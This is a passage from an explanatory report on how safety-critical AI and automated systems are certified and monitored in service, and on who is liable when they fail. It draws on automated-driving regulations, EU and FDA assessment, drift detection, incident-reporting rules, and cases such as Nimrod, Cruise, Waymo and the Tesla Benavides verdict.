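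In September, a British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance on the human benchmark calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it and does not treat any one approach as better than the others. The guidance helps examiners ask questions but does not give them a limit to enforce. Countries may vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first applications could arrive before it is final.

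Japan has raised a more basic difficulty with "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from reading camera images to choosing how to drive. A conventional safety case can divide the shuttle's task into detecting a pedestrian, predicting the pedestrian's path and braking, with evidence for each. In an end-to-end system, these steps may not exist separately. The safety case then has to rely much more on tests of the whole vehicle, and it takes an enormous number of miles to show that serious crashes are rare. According to the Japanese paper, it can also be hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause, so the manufacturer may be unable to show that it has corrected the problem.

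In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology. It expects experience on the road to be the true test.

### China's national standard

China announced a mandatory national standard for automated driving on 4 August 2026, six weeks after the UN vote. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries, but not automated parking. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout a product's life and test in simulation, on test grounds and on roads. Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

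Much of this resembles the UN rules. China's representative told the UN experts that its national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions to fit China's own regulatory system. The two differ more clearly in legal force, because China wrote its standard as binding law for its own market, while the global regulation it voted for in Geneva lets each country decide what to adopt. More detailed provisions would make it easier for an examiner to reject a car and for a manufacturer to know in advance what will pass. They could also become outdated sooner, and a manufacturer may pay less attention to dangers that the provisions do not mention.

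### Conformity assessment in the EU

For most other products, EU law uses conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. Under the AI Act, this can be a self-assessment, in which the provider compares its quality management and technical documents with the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For some systems, a notified body must examine these documents instead. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a member state has designated to assess products. They can refuse to issue a certificate, and without one the provider may not sell the product.

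The Act does not require a safety case by name. The technical documentation it requires covers much of the same material, such as foreseeable risks, training data, test results and oversight measures, but the provider does not have to connect these in one argument. The documentation could include good tests of the model and a good description of the operator's screen without explaining why the two together keep the water safe.

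Providers assess their own AI systems for water, energy and road infrastructure. So nobody outside the provider has to examine the dosing controller before sale, even if it is high-risk. An authority can demand the documents later and order the system off the market. The waterworks can also protect itself by requiring a safety case in the purchase contract and hiring its own expert to look for flaws.

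Medical device law requires a notified body to assess a surgical robot, and the same body checks the AI Act's requirements. It can examine the training data, ask for more tests and run its own if the manufacturer's tests are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. A substantial change after approval generally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial.

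Harmonised standards make a self-assessment easier to defend. If a provider follows one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still act against a dangerous system, but they have to show what is wrong with it. Under some product laws, such as the one on toys, following harmonised standards also lets the manufacturer avoid an outside examination. For high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if the standards also cover the AI Act's requirements.

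The main standards relevant to physical safety were at different stages in 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI within an organisation | Published internationally in 2023, but gives no presumption of compliance |
| prEN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Draft, open for public comment from October 2025 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
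| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, comments closed on 7 October 2026 |

The Official Journal appears to have cited no standard for the AI Act's high-risk requirements by early December 2026. Until it does, providers and notified bodies have to interpret words such as "effectively" and "appropriate" for themselves, and two bodies may reach different conclusions about the same system. The draft standard on risk management lets the provider choose the acceptable level of risk, so even if it is cited, an examiner could confirm that a company followed it without asking whether that level was low enough.

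### Review of medical devices before sale

In the United States, FDA reviewers examine many medical devices before sale. For the highest-risk devices, the manufacturer has to provide valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. Manufacturers of most AI devices take an easier route, in which they show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The reviewers then judge whether the new device is as safe and effective as the old one, so they may never see a complete argument that either is safe.

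The FDA has used safety cases for one kind of device, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs into the body. After many reports of injuries and deaths involving these pumps, it recommended in 2014 that manufacturers include a safety assurance case in their applications. A pump that gives ten times the intended dose is a hazard much like a bad coagulant dose, and a safety case can use the same structure of claims for both.

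In the EU, the manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, whereas it normally does not choose its FDA reviewer. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and visited the factory, but it announced its visits, and the company hid the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced audits of the makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years.

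The FDA also gets part of its funding from manufacturers' fees, but a reviewer there does not lose a customer by rejecting an application.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and reached a very hot air pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

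Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who reviewed the Nimrod accident for the British government, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and its customer, the Ministry of Defence, did not realise how much was unfinished. The ministry's independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, supported signing off the work without properly reading the reports.

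Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that confirmation bias is built into the method. People told to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. In the waterworks example, an engineer who needs the trip to work 99 times in 100 may decide that the two failed tests were the technician's fault. A long document makes this worse, because few readers will check hundreds of pages for what is missing.

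The Nimrod safety case was also written decades after the aircraft was designed. By then, it was much cheaper to write that a fire was improbable than to move a hot pipe away from fuel. An AI developer that writes the case after training the model is also tempted to defend the design rather than change it, especially if launch is a month away. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a life cycle for automated vehicles that bases the safety argument on requirements. If the waterworks writes its claims before it orders the equipment, it can discover that the operator and the trip share a pipe early enough to add a second one cheaply.

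Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from the manufacturer, which decides what to test and record. An examiner who receives just a summary cannot tell whether engineers ran a simulation five times and reported only the best result. The manufacturer can register its test plan and pass criteria in advance, and the examiner can ask for the raw data and choose some tests in secret. Repeating some of the manufacturer's tests is also useful because it shows whether the results are reproducible, though the Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposes confirmatory tests that duplicate a manufacturer's own.

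To counter confirmation bias, the assurance specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want engineers to record reasons each claim could be wrong, which they call "defeaters", and keep them in the case along with the answers. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. A company can give that job to a separate team and reward it for the flaws it finds. Haddon-Cave recommended calling the document a "risk case", keeping it short, and having the people who operate the equipment help write it. Operators may well know about recurring faults, such as a turbidity pipe at a waterworks that clogs every autumn.

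To make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess, a regulator could assign them and collect a fee from each manufacturer. This would cost the manufacturer little more than hiring an assessor directly, but a regulator short of experts would still have few to assign. There is little evidence of how well any of these remedies work, and researchers have rarely compared safety cases with other methods in controlled studies. A regulator that adopts one of the remedies could test it much as engineers test operators, by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the examiners find.

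## Monitoring in service, incidents and liability

A safety case is partly a prediction of how a system will perform in service. The waterworks in the earlier example assumed that its controller would choose a dangerous dose at most 0.2 times a year and that operators would correct nine out of ten of those doses. Operating experience can show whether these figures are right, but only if someone records enough data to check them.

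### What the log has to record

Suppose the water leaving the works turns cloudy one night, and the log contains only the doses. An investigator can see that a dose was too low, but not why it was low or why nobody corrected it. To find out, the investigator needs a record of the sensor readings the model received, its output, the software version and whether the controller was in automatic or manual mode. The log must also record what the screen displayed, when each alert appeared, when the operator responded, what they changed and whether the pump followed the command. All the clocks must agree, because a difference of a few minutes can make a prompt operator look slow.

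| Pattern in the log | Where the failure probably lies |
|---|---|
| Correct readings, wrong dose, no alert | The model, and any monitor that should have caught its error |
| Wrong reading, and a dose that would suit it | The sensor |
| Alert displayed, no response for 40 minutes | Human control, perhaps because of staffing or too many alarms |
| Operator enters a new dose, pump does not change | The override function |
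| Correct dose, operator replaces it with a wrong one | The operator's judgment, or a misleading display |

These are starting points for an investigation. An operator who ignored an alert may have been handling a more urgent one, and the log will show this only if it covers the whole control room.

### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of outputs that people change or reject, is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose the controller proposes 1,000 doses, 50 of them wrong, and the operators override 30 of the wrong ones and none of the others, for an override rate of 3 percent. A year later the rate has fallen to 1.2 percent, or 12 overrides per 1,000 doses.

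The model may have improved and now get only 20 doses wrong, with operators still catching 60 percent of them, so that 8 wrong doses get through, compared with 20 before. Or the model may still get 50 doses wrong, with operators now catching only 24 percent of them, so that 38 get through. Operators override 12 wrong doses in both cases, so the override rate is the same.

To tell the difference, the works can check a random sample of the doses that operators accepted. In a sample of 200, laboratory tests would find between one and two wrong doses on average if the model had improved, and about eight if the operators had become less careful. An easier check is to look at response times. Operators who used to take a minute over each proposal and now take two seconds are probably not checking much.

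A rising override rate is just as ambiguous, because the model may be getting worse or a new team may distrust it. If managers set a target for overrides, staff can meet it without catching any more errors.

### Detecting drift

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, treat drift as the distance between a system's present behaviour and the range of behaviour it was certified for. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate this distance as a single number, so engineers have to track several indirect measurements. The paper is a company's proposal without test results, but its distinction between changes in the system and changes around it is useful. If the model has changed, the company should restrict it or test it again. If the river has changed and the model has not, the old certificate no longer describes the conditions of use, and the company should recertify the system for the new conditions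 or revise its approved operating conditions.

Small drifts are hard to see among daily variations. Suppose the works compares the controller's dose with a laboratory test once a day. The difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 mg per litre, until the model begins to underdose by an average of 1 mg per litre. If engineers investigate only when a single day's difference exceeds 6 mg per litre, they will take an average of about 155 days to notice the drift.

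A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up weak evidence. Each day the engineers subtract an allowance of 0.5 mg from the shortfall and add the result to a running total. They reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and investigate when it reaches 16 mg. With a second total for overdosing, this method detects the same drift in about 29 days. Both methods give a false alarm about once a year.

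CUSUM needs a correct answer to compare with the output, and in medicine that answer may come late. A cancer that an AI missed, for example, may surface only two years later. Meanwhile, hospitals can check whether the images have changed, or whether the share of scans the AI marks as suspicious has suddenly risen, say from 5 to 8 percent. Such a change is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI is wrong.

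Eide and Holt would base a system's permitted uses on its worst confirmed behaviour, not its average. They would set aside a single bad reading until a repeat or other evidence confirmed it, because sensor faults would otherwise shrink the system's permitted uses over time. Each confirmed failure would become a compulsory scenario in the next certification test. They would also store the raw logs so that any alteration could be detected.

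### Updating a model without a new approval

Retraining can correct drift, but makes earlier test results out of date. If every update needed a new approval, manufacturers might leave a deteriorating model in use. In December 2022, the US Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without a new application.

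As Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, summarises it, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will validate and introduce them, and assesses their risks. Suppose a company sells AI that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and expects hospitals to buy new X-ray machines. Its plan might work like this:

1. The company may retrain the model on images from new machines, but may not extend it to other diseases.
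2. It must test each new version on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.
3. The new version must detect at least as large a share of cancers on the new machines as the approved version did on the old ones, within a stated margin. It must not become worse for women with dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see.
4. If the version passes, the company installs it at a few hospitals first, tells users what has changed and keeps the old version ready.
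5. If it fails, the company may not release it. Any change outside the plan needs a new FDA review.

The third step has to compare each update with the version that the FDA approved. If each update were allowed to detect 2 percentage points fewer cancers than the version before it, five updates could lower detection by 10 points without breaking the rule. The plan covers only the software, so the manufacturer should separately retest the radiologists who use it.

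### Reporting deadlines

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to national authorities once they establish that the system caused or probably caused it. The reporting deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. In the United States, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with Level 2 or higher automation. Its current version took effect on 16 June 2025, and NHTSA sought to extend the reporting programme in 2026.

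| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| EU: serious incident in general | 15 days |
| EU: death | 10 days |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| US: crash with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days |
| US: lesser crash of a driverless car with more than $1,000 of property damage | Monthly |

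A European provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the findings. Otherwise an update could erase the behaviour that caused the accident. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Deployers must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer.

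The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, which gives providers a reason to blame the user. But its examples of reportable incidents include a physician's wrong diagnosis caused by an AI's incorrect analysis. By that reasoning, an operator's failure to catch a wrong dose would not excuse the provider from reporting it.

Article 73, the EU AI Act's rule on reporting serious incidents, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the amending regulation did not postpone it. However, the rules that define high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there appears to be almost nothing to report before then. Even afterwards, Article 73 will do little about many physical hazards. It does not cover cars or aircraft, and machinery will have its own version. Makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under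 it, because other laws already require them to report injuries.

The American order covers any system that was in use within 30 seconds before the crash, so automation switching off just before impact does not exempt a company from reporting. The order has become less demanding for Level 2 cars. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* notes that a crash no longer has to be reported merely because the car needed towing. Companies can report only the crashes they know about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data will learn of many more crashes than one that depends on customers' complaints, so comparing their totals is misleading.

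### How pollution would come to light

Injured people can complain, but damage to a river is reported only if someone notices it. At Rivington it was easy to notice because the water turned orange. If a dosing AI released slightly too much of a colourless chemical every night, its log might show only normal operation, and the number of fish might fall gradually over a year.

Under the Act, providers of AI for water and energy infrastructure need to report only fundamental-rights incidents. For other incidents, the Commission's draft relies on a separate directive that requires critical entities to report significant disruptions to essential services within 24 hours. A waterworks that pollutes a river while still supplying clean water has not disrupted its service, so the accident might not have to be reported under either law.

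Other EU law partly fills the gap. The Environmental Liability Directive requires operators to inform the authorities of environmental damage without delay, and a discharge permit may require regular measurements. But operators need not mention AI in those reports, so an authority could receive ten reports about the same faulty model without seeing a connection. The works could detect the damage sooner by putting an independent sensor at its outfall and matching the readings with the controller's log. A regulator could link incidents across sites by asking about automated control on its pollution form.

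### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, which dragged her about six metres.

Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. Here it was the wrong choice of safe state, and the decision depended on a component that could not locate the woman. Nobody could have stopped the car remotely in the few seconds available.

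The next day, Cruise staff tried to show regulators the video, in some cases over a poor connection, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash.

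Cruise estimated that a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed the fault. Cruise took five weeks to correct it. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over its incomplete reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

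### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In Austin, cameras on the buses had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. None had hit a child, so the crash-reporting order would not have revealed the pattern.

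Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars in December. A software recall is a formal notice of a defect, which the company can usually correct over a mobile connection, so the cars did not have to visit a workshop.

The problem returned in January 2026, when a car in Austin requested help and the remote helper mentioned earlier wrongly replied that a bus had no warning signals on. The recall had corrected the software's own decisions, but it had not ruled out wrong answers from remote helpers. Investigators could separate the two failures because they had a record of the question and the reply. Before closing an incident, a company should therefore check for other ways the same dangerous action could happen, including wrong advice from a remote helper.

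### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

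One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room indicated that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve was stuck open. Operators who trusted the light misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Early accounts focused on their mistake. Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a confused crew to fly the aircraft.

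Htin applies the idea to Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber faced no criminal charges, although it had weakened the car's braking and reduced the crew to one.

The Tempe crash only partly supports Elish's argument about misplaced blame, because the operator was watching a television show. A useful test for blame is whether a trained, alert person with the same information and time could have prevented the harm. Such a person probably could have prevented the Tempe crash, so the operator deserved some blame, but so did the company that gave her a task at which people predictably fail. Elish's detailed case histories show how misplaced blame arises, but not how often.

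### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided the blame for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It struck a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), McGee admitted being distracted and settled separately.

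The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on such a road and that it did too little to monitor them. Jurors found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

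The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said it could not find data that the car had uploaded minutes after the crash, and that a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. A log that only the manufacturer can read gives little protection to an operator whom the manufacturer blames for a crash.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages and emphasises the driver's larger share of the fault. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. This objection has some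 merit, because carmakers need to know in advance what the law requires. But if courts accepted it fully, companies in an industry could avoid liability by all leaving out the same safeguard.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

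### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software and AI, even if nobody proves negligence. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

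It differs from the Florida verdict in how it treats a third person's mistake. If a defect and a driver's carelessness together injure a bystander, the manufacturer owes the bystander full compensation and can try to recover part of it from the driver. The victim still has to prove the defect, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

Courts must presume that the AI caused the harm if technical complexity makes this too difficult to explain and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely. Htin mentions only the first condition. The European Commission had proposed a further directive to help people prove fault in AI cases, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

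Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers some losses but not others:

| Loss after an AI failure | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A family's house or car | Yes |
| The defective product itself | No |
| A factory's machines, or other property used only for work | No |
| Polluted soil in a private garden | Probably, as damage to property |
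| Dead wild fish and a damaged river | No |

The Environmental Liability Directive can make the company that runs the works pay to restore the river. The company can then recover the money from its AI supplier only if their contract allows it. Victims generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for only six months, so a cautious operator would keep them much longer.

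### Does liability make oversight real?

American courts often judge negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose unannounced drills cost a waterworks $40,000 a year and cut the yearly probability of a $100 million outbreak from 0.001 to 0.0005. The drills prevent an expected $50,000 of harm a year, so it would be negligent to skip them.

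Nobody knows the two probabilities unless the works has measured how many failures its operators catch. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that outsiders cannot see whether someone is able to oversee a system. They can see that the company assigned and trained that person, but this is poor evidence that the person would catch an error. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has reason to buy training certificates and signed procedures.

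Under Htin's proposals, companies would have to train people to handle AI failures and design jobs that keep them alert, and a court could treat a system that encourages complacency as defective. Following a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, would count as initial evidence that a developer took reasonable care. That would make the law more predictable, but it could also push companies to focus on paperwork.

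Strict product liability avoids much of this problem, because careful documentation does not excuse a defective product. If a manufacturer has to pay when operators predictably miss errors, it has a reason to improve the display or add an independent monitor. But the manufacturer does not control how many people the works employs at night, and the works may face only a negligence claim. Insurers could lower premiums for good drill results, but some introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

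Liability can also discourage testing. If a plant finds that its operators catch only 75 percent of seeded failures and does nothing, a victim's lawyer can use that result in court, whereas a plant that never ran the test has no result to be used against it. Legislators could remove the advantage of not testing by requiring the tests. They could also stop lawyers from using the results, much as aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes, but victims would lose useful evidence.
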